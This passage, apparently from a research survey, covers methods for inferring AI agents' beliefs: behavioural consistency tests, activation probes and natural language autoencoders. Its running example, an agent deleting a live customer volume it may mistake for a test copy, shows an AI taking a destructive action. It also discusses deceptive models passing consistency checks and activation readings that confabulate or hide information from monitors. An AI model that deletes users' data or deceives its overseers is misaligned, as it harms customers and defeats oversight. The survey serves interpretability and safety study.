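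All of these comparisons rely on some assumption about the model's goals. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that assumes much less. For example, a model might state a 30% chance of heart disease for many patients, but diagnose some of them as ill and others as healthy. If the 30% reflects all the model's information about their condition, the patients it diagnoses as ill should turn out to be ill no more often than the others. If they are ill more often, the model used information in its diagnoses that it left out of the stated probability.

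They ran this test on GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, using four diagnosis tasks. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, though often by a small amount. Knowing the action as well as the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 15% for Llama 4 Scout, but only about 5% or 6% for the others. Some of those smaller averages were within the margin of error of zero.

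Yamin and colleagues point out that a model could pass this test and still be deceptive, because passing only means that some rational agent with the stated belief could have behaved the same way. A model with a false belief about orders-2 could also pass if it would honestly report that belief, because its words and actions would agree.

These studies disagree with Smolin and Wilder's partly because they tested different models. The large mismatches come mostly from older or smaller models, and Smolin and Wilder also found weak models to be much less coherent. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, among the strongest models that Pal and colleagues tested, was sometimes less consistent than small open models, so age and size don't fully explain the disagreement. The studies also used different standards. Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate threshold for each prompt, so a model told to act at 20% still counts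 as coherent if it always waits for 40%. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with the best one under the stated payoffs. Smolin and Wilder's prompts also told the model to reason before it answered, while one of Pal and colleagues' confidence measures allowed only a "T" or an "F".

An investigator can reasonably start with the probability that a strong recent model states, then check it against a few of the model's choices at different stakes.

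### Recovering a whole map from behavior

The inferences so far have each concerned a single claim, but behavior can also tell us about an entire world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on taxi routes through Manhattan without ever showing them a map. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southeast". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks.

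Given new pairs of places, the models produced valid routes between them 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the shortest possible. Nearly every next turn was legal.

However, legal turns are weak evidence of a correct map, because many intersections allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns that each hold 1,000 disks. If a program picks columns at random, without tracking the board, over 99% of its moves are still legal because the columns are almost never full.

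They therefore tested longer stretches of behavior. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same moves can follow either one, so a model that knows where it is should treat them alike. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 out of 1 on this test and the random-walk model scored 0.50. They also tested whether the models treated different situations differently. The random-walk model was nearly perfect, while the shortest-path model did poorly.

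Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes between 6,400 pairs of places. They kept the real intersections, used a real street wherever one could explain a step, and invented a street only when nothing else fit. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. Random errors didn't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the map they recovered was much closer to the real one.

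The practical consequences appeared when the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing the model's chosen turn with another legal one. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

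The two models are indistinguishable in ordinary driving, but a few detours show that the shortest-path model can't find a route from places outside its planned path. The same idea should help with agents, because an unexpected but harmless change in the environment can expose a false belief that routine work never depends on.

Vafa and colleagues found similar problems in ordinary language models. GPT-4 solved all their seating puzzles when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 on the test of treating equivalent situations alike.

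The random-walk model is harder to explain, because its implied map was tangled, yet it coped with detours at half of all turns. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the model's activations and concluded that its map of Manhattan was fine. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the position in the activations, as if moving the taxi to another corner. In 200 scenes, the model then chose the right turn for the new corner 93% of the time, and it never did so when they left the position alone.

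The model makes illegal turns because it loses track of its position. This happens mainly late in a long ride, when the destination is still far away. Such moments make up 0.1% of the situations in training-style rides but 5.4% of those in the rides used to draw the map. The model's activations represent thousands of intersections in a small shared space, so the signals for different intersections overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for another intersection can dominate, and the model makes a turn that would be legal there. Strengthening the signal for the true position throughout the ride raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%.

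Often, then, the model had a false belief about where it was, and the tangled map didn't show what it believed about Manhattan's streets. But in about a quarter of the illegal turns, the true intersection had the strongest signal and weaker signals from other intersections still caused the wrong choice, so these errors are closer to slips than to false beliefs.

Beckmann and colleagues also re-examined the test with two routes to the same intersection. In all 146 pairs they inspected, the activations represented the correct shared position for both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. Those pairs failed because the rest of the ride was difficult. An investigator relying on behavior would have wrongly concluded that the model was confused about its position at the intersection, and might have tried to teach it the street map again.

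The behavioral diagnosis is better supported for the shortest-path model. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the positions of only 12.7% of intersections from that model, though it did have a usable representation of the direction to the destination. A model can produce impossible routes either because its map is poor or because it tracks its position incorrectly on a good map.

### Why the same choices fit many beliefs

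The taxi models had a known task, but when the goal is also unknown, choices are even weaker evidence about beliefs. The threshold rule has this problem. An agent that deletes orders-2 must have a probability above L/(L + G), but we don't know the agent's L. If it regards losing the live orders as only twice as bad as freeing the space is good, the threshold drops to 67%, so an agent at 70% would still delete the volume. If it doesn't mind losing the orders at all, any probability is consistent with deleting the volume.

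Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They studied how to infer people's goals from their behavior when people also make mistakes. They describe a person as a goal plus a planner, which turns the goal into behavior and includes any biases and false beliefs. They showed that any goal fits any behavior, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the goal and always produce the observed behavior.

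Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation doesn't help. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out silly ones, such as a planner that ignores its goal. They measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goal and the planner, and by this measure the silly explanations are among the simplest. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, and "the agent wants to do exactly what it does, and does it" adds almost nothing to that.

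The sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the agent has the reverse goal and always picks the worst option for achieving it. For the volume, the sensible explanation might be that the agent wants to protect customer data and thinks orders-2 is a copy. In the opposite explanation, the agent wants to destroy customer data but fails in every case except this one.

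This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it holds for any reasonable language, but they can't define "reasonable" exactly. They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions about goals or planning that can't be inferred from the behavior.

The methods described above all do this at some point. Smolin and Wilder state the payoffs and tie the belief to the model's own numbers. Yamin and colleagues assume almost nothing about the goal except that the value of a diagnosis depends on whether the patient is ill and not on other details in the file. They note that without this assumption, they could explain any pattern of choices without any belief about the illness.

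### Assumptions that make the inference possible

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, show what such assumptions can achieve. They wanted to infer people's mistaken beliefs about how a machine responds to its controls. A pilot who crashes may have the right goal and choose sensibly, given a wrong idea of what the controls do. The method makes four assumptions:

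- The observer knows the person's goal in the tasks used for learning.
- The person acts nearly optimally for that goal according to their own beliefs. Better-looking actions are more likely, but mistakes happen.
- The person has the same beliefs in every task.
- Optionally, the beliefs aren't too far from reality, so that whatever the person expects an action to do is something that another available action really would do.

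The method then searches for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely. For each candidate set of beliefs, it calculates how valuable each action would seem to the person, counting later steps as well as the immediate result. The probability of an action a in situation s is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q is this apparent value. A candidate fits well if the actions the person took have high apparent values.

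Inferring beliefs from choices on only one task can go badly wrong. If someone keeps steering toward a landing pad, a belief that every control leads to the pad could explain all their choices. Adding tasks with different goals rules this out, since the same belief must also explain steering toward other places. In simulations, where Reddy and colleagues knew the true beliefs, more tasks made the inferred beliefs more accurate. Inferring the goal and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known goals, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

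Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags were in a different place in each of nine tasks. The players crashed often, and the beliefs inferred from their play described a game that runs slower than the real one. The researchers used these beliefs to build an assistant. Whenever a player pressed a control, the assistant worked out what the player expected to happen and fired whichever thruster would make it happen. With its help, the players landed more often and crashed less. Their agreement with "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

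This is encouraging but indirect evidence that the inferred beliefs were right, since nobody knows what the players believed. The assistant also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which might make the game easier for anyone. And players who know the game's true speed could still play as if it were slow because they can't plan fast enough. Reddy and colleagues mention a similar possibility, that people understand the real physics but plan with a simplified version of it. The inferred beliefs were also simple, with at most seven adjustable numbers in the continuous tasks, far fewer than an agent's beliefs about a company's servers would need.

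Some of these assumptions are easier to satisfy for an AI agent than for a person. The investigator can set the task in the instructions, copy the agent at the same point in its run, and give each copy a different job. One copy might have to free disk space and another to back up every volume customers depend on. An agent that thinks the volume orders-2 is a test copy would likely delete it in the first job and leave it out of the backup in the second. A careless agent that knows the volume is live might also delete it, but would have no reason to leave it out of the backup. An agent that wanted to destroy the order data would act like the mistaken one in both jobs, so the investigator still has to assume that the agent is trying to do what it was asked.

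## Reading a chosen belief from activations with a probe

An agent's choices are evidence of a belief only if we assume something about its goals. Investigators who can record the model's activations can instead look for the belief with a probe. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so investigators need a candidate belief first. Log reviews like the ones above are a good source of candidates.

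### How to build a probe

Suppose we want to know whether an agent believes that the volume it is handling serves live customers. There are five steps:

1. Write the proposition so that it is clearly true or false in every case.
2. Collect many situations in which it varies. We could run the agent in replicas of the account, half of the time with a live volume and half with a test copy. The names shouldn't give away the answer, or the probe may only learn to spot the word "prod".
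3. Record the activations at one layer and one token, such as the last token before the agent writes its command.
4. Fit the probe to part of the data.
5. Test it on situations it hasn't seen, including new volume names.

The usual choice is a logistic probe. If h is the list of activations, the probe's probability that the proposition is true is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w holds one weight for each activation, w·h is the weighted sum, and b is a constant. The probability is 50% when w·h + b is 0, 88% when it is 2, and 12% when it is −2. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only w and b, to minimize the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label.

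A model doesn't hold all its information at every layer and token, so a probe may fail because it reads the wrong one. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tried several layers and read the final token of the prompt, where the model needs the relevant information to choose its next token. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that told true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy at layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. In later layers, this information either disappeared or could no longer be found by a linear classifier. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested models on stories about objects moving between boxes and found that the final token in Llama 3.1 70B did not hold the contents of all the boxes at once.

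High accuracy can also be misleading. The box stories have seven boxes with up to three objects each. If every box is full, a probe that always answers "not present" for a given box is right about 18 of the 21 objects, or 86%, without using the activations at all. The simplest control is to compare the probe with a rule that always gives the most common answer.

A control task trains the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. For example, we could flip a coin for each volume name and train a probe to predict the result whenever that name appears. If this probe did nearly as well as the real one, the real one might be recognizing names instead of reading the model's beliefs about them. Powerful probes are especially likely to recognize names, or to work out the answer from other information in the activations, so many researchers prefer linear probes.

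A good control also rules out a specific rival explanation. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave ordinary language models sequences of symbols from 40 random processes with hidden states. Linear probes could read the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden states, and they did better than the same probes on shuffled or random targets. A rival explanation is that the model only tracks which symbol is likely to come next. For some processes, the hidden-state probabilities and the next-symbol probabilities carry equivalent information, so no linear probe can distinguish them. For the others, the probes' advantage over the controls was about as large as the theory predicted. In the volume example, a rival explanation might be that the model only tracks whether the log has mentioned customers.

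### The labelling trap

A probe needs labels, and the easiest label to get is the true state of the volume. This is a problem when the goal is to find false beliefs, because if the agent mistakes a live volume for a copy, the label is still "live" and training pushes the probe toward "live" as well. The activations may contain other clues to the truth, such as the words "in use" from a listing that the agent processed but didn't act on, and the probe can learn to use those clues instead of the agent's belief.

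*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates this with a forecaster who relies on an uncle's stock tips. The uncle is always wrong, so the forecaster reverses every tip and makes accurate forecasts. The forecasts are based entirely on what the uncle says, but the uncle doesn't believe them and will buy stocks according to his original tips.

A probe trained on the true state can therefore differ from the model's belief, whether that belief is true or false. If the probe labels a live volume "copy", the error might be the agent's or the probe's, and we can't tell which from accuracy figures.

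One partial solution is to train the probe only on easy cases, in which the agent almost certainly knows the volume, so that the labels match both the truth and the agent's belief. But the probe may still learn the clue to the truth instead of the belief, because the two match in easy cases. Labels based on what the agent says are no better, because they would train the probe to predict statements, and the agent never states the false beliefs the probe is meant to find.

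A better check uses the agent's actions. Where the decoded state is false, we can ask whether the action fits the decoded state or the true one. Suppose an agent's job is to delete test copies and leave live volumes alone. These numbers are invented:

| True state | Decoded state | Cases | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Copy | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| Live | Live | 940 | 19 (2%) |
| Live | Copy | 60 | 48 (80%) |

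The first two rows suggest that the agent deletes a volume about 90% of the time when it believes the volume is a copy and 2% of the time when it believes the volume is live. The 60 cases in the last row are some mixture of false beliefs and probe errors. If f is the share of false beliefs, then

0.90f + 0.02(1 − f) = 0.80

which gives f = 0.89, or about 53 of the 60 cases. If the agent had deleted only 6 of the 60, f would be 0.09, and nearly all of these cases would be probe errors.

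This calculation assumes that the agent acts on its beliefs as reliably in the disputed cases as in the others. It can also be circular, because the activations just before a command may already contain the decision to delete, and a probe that detects that decision will always seem to agree with the action. Giving the agent the backup job in half of the runs helps with this too, because a probe that only detects upcoming deletions will miss the belief in those runs. Reading the activations earlier, right after the agent lists the volumes, should also help.

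Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a version of this check. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to reach a goal square on a grid it could see in full. They trained a probe to predict what each square contained, used it to reconstruct the agent's map, and computed the best moves on both the decoded map and the true one. On average, 57.9% of the agent's bad moves would have been good on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that inaccurate or fuzzy maps explain a substantial fraction of the failures.

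The other half of their data makes this less convincing. Averaged over grid sizes, 86.9% of the agent's moves were optimal on the true map and 82.5% on the decoded one. Moves optimal on both maps count equally toward the two figures, so the agent must have made more moves that fit only the true map than only the decoded one. The gap was large on the smallest grids (97.3% against 90.1%), where the probe seems to have caused most of the disagreements between the maps. It almost disappeared on the largest grids (78.7% against 78.5%), so more of the errors in the decoded map there could be the agent's. Some moves also match a map by luck, because there are only four possible moves and often two are equally good.

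Arghal and colleagues suggest that reducing a blurry map to one position for the agent and one for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the true map did. But allowing more positions probably also makes more moves count as optimal.

### Beakers, boards and facts

Well before language models became agents, researchers were probing the models' activations for the situations described in a text. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) tested two early models, BART and T5, on texts about beakers of colored liquid. Each text began by stating what every beaker contained. A probe took the activations at the words that introduced a beaker and picked that beaker's most likely final contents from all the possibilities.

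The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a model trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. As Arghal and colleagues recount, Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that the model had developed a representation of the board that affected its predictions, and Nanda and colleagues showed that a linear probe could read it. Othello suits this research unusually well. Researchers can work out the board from the list of moves, so they can label it automatically and with certainty. The board also determines which moves are legal, so they know how editing the model's representation of it should change the predictions. In 2024 Feng, Russell and Steinhardt introduced propositional probes, which decode whole propositions about the situation a text describes.

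An agent is more often wrong about things it has to infer because nobody has told it about them. Sobotka and colleagues' study covers that case.

### Hidden information in three games

Sobotka and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on three kinds of games in which some information is hidden from the player:

- In repeated matrix games, two players each choose A or B in every round, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent follows a fixed strategy, such as playing A 30% of the time, which the model has to infer from past rounds.
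- In a larger version of Kuhn poker, three players each hold one card from a deck numbered 1 to 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The model sees the bets but not the other players' cards.
- In The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know the word.

They collected 4,000 trials of the matrix games, 2,000 of poker and 1,168 of The Chameleon. They trained linear probes on 65% of these, used 15% to choose settings such as the layer, and tested the probes on the rest (800, 400 and 230 trials). They also asked each model directly about the same hidden information. The prompts told the models to give only an answer, so the models wrote no reasoning before their moves or reports.

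The probes were more accurate than the models' own reports at identifying the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of the matrix game (the pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone), an opponent's card, and the chameleon. They were not more accurate in the fifth comparison, which was identifying the secret word. In some comparisons, the reports were only slightly more accurate than always giving the most common answer.

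The exception was the comparison on secret words. Sobotka and colleagues explain that they couldn't use their standard linear probe there because words, unlike cards, have no order. They instead measured how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each word. This method required no training on correct answers, and it did worse than asking the model. In the other four comparisons, the probes had trained on the true state of thousands of games, while the models had no training in reporting it. The probes' advantage may therefore come partly from this training. A probe could learn, for instance, how a certain pattern of bets relates to an opponent's card, even if the model had never inferred this.

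The probes became less accurate when the model had to combine more steps of inference. In a further experiment with matrix games, the prompt described two types of opponent, and the probe had to say which type the model was facing:

| What the model had to work out | Accuracy (50% is guessing) |
|---|---|
| How often the opponent plays A, and which stated strategy that matches | Above 75% for the larger models |
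| The same, but separately for red and blue rounds | Below 65% |
| Each type's equilibrium strategy from its payoffs, then the match | Similar or lower, and sometimes close to guessing |

The probes did well on individual steps, such as estimating the opponent's strategy or finding the equilibrium, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining the steps. This matters for agents because deciding whether a volume is live may require combining a listing, a naming convention and a configuration file.

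Sobotka and colleagues also checked whether the decoded beliefs changed correctly as evidence came in. In one of their prompts, the first type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and the second plays A 63% of the time, so each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. They calculated the correlation between the actual changes in the log odds and the correct changes. In early rounds, this correlation was much higher for decoded beliefs than for reported ones. But for decoded beliefs it fell below half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games, and by the third turn of the other two. The later changes were also too small, as if the models had begun giving new evidence too little weight.

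In Llama 3.1, the opponent's first and latest moves were the easiest to read from the activations, and moves from the middle of the game were the hardest. If agents on long jobs behave similarly, they may keep acting on an early impression after later output has contradicted it. The prompts were short and the games were simple, so the result is only a reason to look for such errors.

### Why the games mostly show silent true beliefs

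In four comparisons, the probes won because they identified the truth more often than the models stated it. For example, a probe might read the right card from the activations while the model names the wrong one. If the model has a belief in such a case, it is a true belief that the model doesn't report.

If the model had a silent false belief, its activations would represent the wrong card, and it would bet as if its opponent held that card. Sobotka and colleagues scored their probes against the real card, so they would count this as a probe error, just as they would if the model had no belief about the card or the probe misread its belief. The low accuracy on multi-step inferences is ambiguous in the same way, because Llama might have a firm but false belief about its opponent's type or be undecided between the two types.

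To separate these cases, we would need to look at what the models did when the decoded state was false, as in the volume example. Sobotka and colleagues compared the models' moves with the best response to the decoded strategy and found a different problem. The model often gave the best response a probability above 90% when it was A, the first option in the prompt, but a much lower probability when it was B, even if the decoded belief clearly favored B. These failures look like slips, because the model seems to have the relevant belief but prefers whichever option comes first. An investigator who inferred the belief from the choice of A alone would wrongly attribute that choice to a false belief.

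They also tried to change the beliefs. A linear probe's weights define a direction in the activations, so adding a multiple of that direction should push the model toward a particular belief, such as that an opponent holds a high card. They then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it made when the opponent actually held one. This happened in around 70% of 300 trials in the matrix games, but for gpt-oss 20B in poker (200 trials) the rate was close to the 50% expected by chance.

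Sobotka and colleagues conclude that the models' beliefs affect their actions only weakly. The results could also fit a stronger connection that the probe didn't detect. Training the probe selects the direction that best predicts the hidden card, but the model may use a different direction when it bets. Okcu and colleagues make the same distinction in their grid-world study, where decoding shows only that information is available, not that the model uses it.

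Writing the decoded belief into the prompt had a much larger effect on the models' choices and partly corrected their preference for the first option, but it didn't consistently increase their earnings. A more accurate belief about an opponent helps only if the model can work out how to act on it.

### Objections to truth probes

Each probe described so far is trained to detect one proposition in one setting. A more ambitious approach is to look for a general marker of truth, so that one probe could detect whether a model believes any given sentence. Azaria and Mitchell tried this by training probes on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B, and they were 81% to 83% accurate on general science, a subject the probes had not been trained on.

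Levinstein and Herrmann then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy on negated science statements fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. They trained new probes on more data, including the original science statements and negated statements about companies, but these reached only 53–60% on the negated science statements. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple positive sentences.

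More training data might fix negation, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the underlying problem would remain. To train a probe, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes and which the model should know. Among such statements, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and commonly believed, or being true and easy to verify online. A probe that detects one of these properties would score as well as a probe that detects truth, and the two would differ only on other sentences, including the disputed ones we most want to ask about.

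Another method, contrast-consistent search, uses no labels and so avoids the labelling trap. Burns and colleagues introduced it in 2022. It takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains the probe to minimize

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if one of the probabilities is close to 0, which keeps the probe from assigning 50% to every statement. The hope is that only a representation of truth will make both terms small.

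In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probes satisfied both terms almost perfectly and were still only 50% to 57% accurate. The probe at the model's last layer had learned to detect the word "not". Its average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that better data preparation might hide the negation, but other properties would still satisfy the formula. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, and the probability that it isn't both, also add up to 1.

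Another problem is that the second term pushes every answer toward 0 or 1, so a probe trained this way can't distinguish 95% from 99.99%. We would want to make that distinction with the 99.9% threshold for deleting orders-2, for example.

These objections are less damaging to a probe for one proposition about an agent's situation. We don't need a general marker of truth to ask whether the agent thinks a volume is live. We also set up the volumes ourselves, so we can label them correctly and vary the clues that usually go with being live, by giving live volumes names like "test-7" and attaching copies to running machines. But we can only vary the clues we think of. If the probe depends on one we missed, it will fail when that clue suggests a different answer from the one the agent believes, and this may be what happens when the agent is mistaken.

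### Do the decoded states count as beliefs?

Even a probe that works on every test case might find a state that isn't a belief. In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed the four requirements described above: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They don't expect any one of these to be enough. Azaria and Mitchell selected their probes for accuracy alone, Burns and colleagues relied on coherence, and both methods found something other than belief.

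Use is the hardest to test. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If researchers edit its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, a model that uses this belief should switch to the newspaper. If it chose the apple or stopped making sense, the edit would have broken something else. In less obvious cases, researchers need to know the model's goal to say what the right change would be, because a model whose goal is to deceive also benefits from true beliefs but will act on them differently from an honest model.

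None of the probing studies above meets all four requirements:

| | Accuracy | Coherence | Uniformity | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probes rebuilt by Levinstein and Herrmann | 69% to 97% on a new subject | Fails on negations | Works across subjects but not across sentence forms | Not tested |
| Sobotka and colleagues | Good for single inferences, sometimes near guessing for combined ones | Responds correctly to new evidence at first, then drifts | A separate probe for each hidden fact | Steering works about 70% of the time in one game, near chance for one model in another |
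| Arghal and colleagues | At best 76% of squares | Often places the agent or the goal on several squares at once | One probe for five grid sizes, but a single task | Most moves fit the map, but edits to one layer had no effect |

The coherence entry for Sobotka and colleagues overstates how well their work meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement. That requirement concerns beliefs at one moment, such as whether a statement and its negation get opposite answers. Herrmann and Levinstein deliberately leave change over time for later work. Nobody reworded the games to see whether the decoded belief stayed the same.

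Uniformity may matter less for our purposes. Herrmann and Levinstein describe it as a practical requirement, because a single method that works everywhere lets researchers read beliefs on subjects they have no labels for. An investigator with one question about one agent can train a separate probe for that question. But investigating the PocketOS deletion alone would take at least three probes, one for each belief that might explain it.

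The evidence is mixed on whether the same direction in a model's activations marks correctness across subjects. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that separate correct from incorrect answers. In two small models, the directions for science questions, school biology and a test of truthfulness were almost at right angles to each other, so they had little in common. A direction learned from science questions didn't work on the truthfulness test. The paper also makes the broader claim that activations contain more information about correctness than the model's output shows. That claim is best treated as unsettled, because the paper has also circulated under a title that conflicts with it, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

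Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, are more optimistic. They tested language models against all four requirements, probing both the main stream of activations and single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models were highly sensitive to truth, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Training probes on varied data produced directions that were consistent across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for the attention heads.

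This is a good reply to the claim that probes can't find anything like a belief, and it suggests some of the early failures came from narrow training data. It doesn't solve the labelling trap, because we would expect a probe to be sensitive to truth whether it finds true beliefs or finds the truth by another route.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues avoid this problem by dropping the accuracy requirement. They define a belief by its role in guiding the model, whether or not the model holds it to be true, so they can track two competing answers without labelling either as the model's real opinion. When they amplified one of the answers in the activations, the model's final answer switched to it in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, a stronger effect than Sobotka and colleagues found in most of their games.

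This definition doesn't distinguish being mistaken from playing along. If the user insists that New York is the capital of France and tells the model to treat the user's word as final, a representation of New York may guide the answer without the model being wrong about France. Similarly, an agent instructed to treat every volume as a test copy could delete orders-2 because it represents that volume as a copy. Correcting the instructions would then help more than correcting any belief.

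Herrmann and Levinstein left for later work the task of extending these methods to systematically false beliefs. This requires cases in which the model's belief is known to be false, which researchers can create by planting the belief themselves.

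## Translating activations into text when the belief is not known in advance

A probe for whether an agent thinks orders-2 is live can't reveal a mistake about the delete command, or any other error nobody has suspected. Investigators can look for such errors with tools that describe an activation in words. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

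### How a natural language autoencoder works

An NLA consists of two language models, both of which begin as copies of the model under investigation. The verbalizer turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Training repeats four steps:

1. The researchers run the original model, which never changes, on some text and record its activation at one token and one layer.
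2. They insert this activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it, which we can call a reading.
3. The reconstructor receives only the reading and produces an activation.
4. The training algorithm compares the two activations. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the difference, and rewards the verbalizer for readings that led to a small one.

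If h is the original activation and AR(z) is the one rebuilt from the reading z, training minimizes the average of ‖h − AR(z)‖². The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.70. Anthropic's NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

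The formula does not require readable English, and in some early runs the verbalizer drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They trained both models on these summaries first, then used a penalty to keep the verbalizer close to this starting point.

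One of the paper's cases looks like a silent false belief that nobody had thought to probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian answer, the readings mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. In five conversations, each answered in a different language, the readings referred to that language well in advance and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The model seemed to assume that the user's first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer still in the original language.

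### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

Suppose the verbalizer called every test copy "live" and every live volume a "test copy", and the reconstructor learned to swap them back. The reconstruction would be just as good, but anyone who took the readings literally would get every volume wrong. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves more generally that relabelling the words consistently leaves every reconstruction score unchanged, so no such score can guarantee that a reader learns the truth.

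Private codes don't seem to be the main problem in practice. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the readings, shuffled them or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï found signs of a private convention in one of two NLAs for open models, but the readings from both were poor at distinguishing true accounts from similar false ones.

A more common problem is that false details can carry real information. If a text is about a Korean dynasty, a reading that names the wrong king still conveys the country, the period and the subject, all of which the reconstructor can use. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a reading identifies an activation, which it can do even if it describes the activation wrongly.

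*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a replication on Qwen 3.6-27B, found that about 90% of the names, numbers and quotations in the readings had no support in the input. Yet replacing these details with others of the same kind lowered the FVE by 0.219 on average, while replacing the topics and styles lowered it by 0.072.

Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, trained one NLA on Claude's usual summaries and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. Their final FVEs were almost the same, 0.70 and 0.68. But 7.6% of the first NLA's claims were plausible descriptions of the text, compared with 0.7% of the second's. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word correctly, which may explain much of the second NLA's FVE.

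Zhang and Turner's work also bears on an early criticism, made in the May 2026 blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, that the readings partly reflect Opus 4.5's idea of what a model's thoughts sound like. When Zhang and Turner added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, the verbalizer stopped producing it within 100 training steps. So training removes additions that don't help reconstruction, but it can leave falsehoods in place.

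The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is more accurate than these small NLAs. The input supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about specific details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models and found that 76% to 93% of claims lacked support or contradicted the input. When they retrained NLAs, the rate of invented claims rose as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that it stayed roughly flat. The readings also became more informative. From a reading alone, a language model could pick the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

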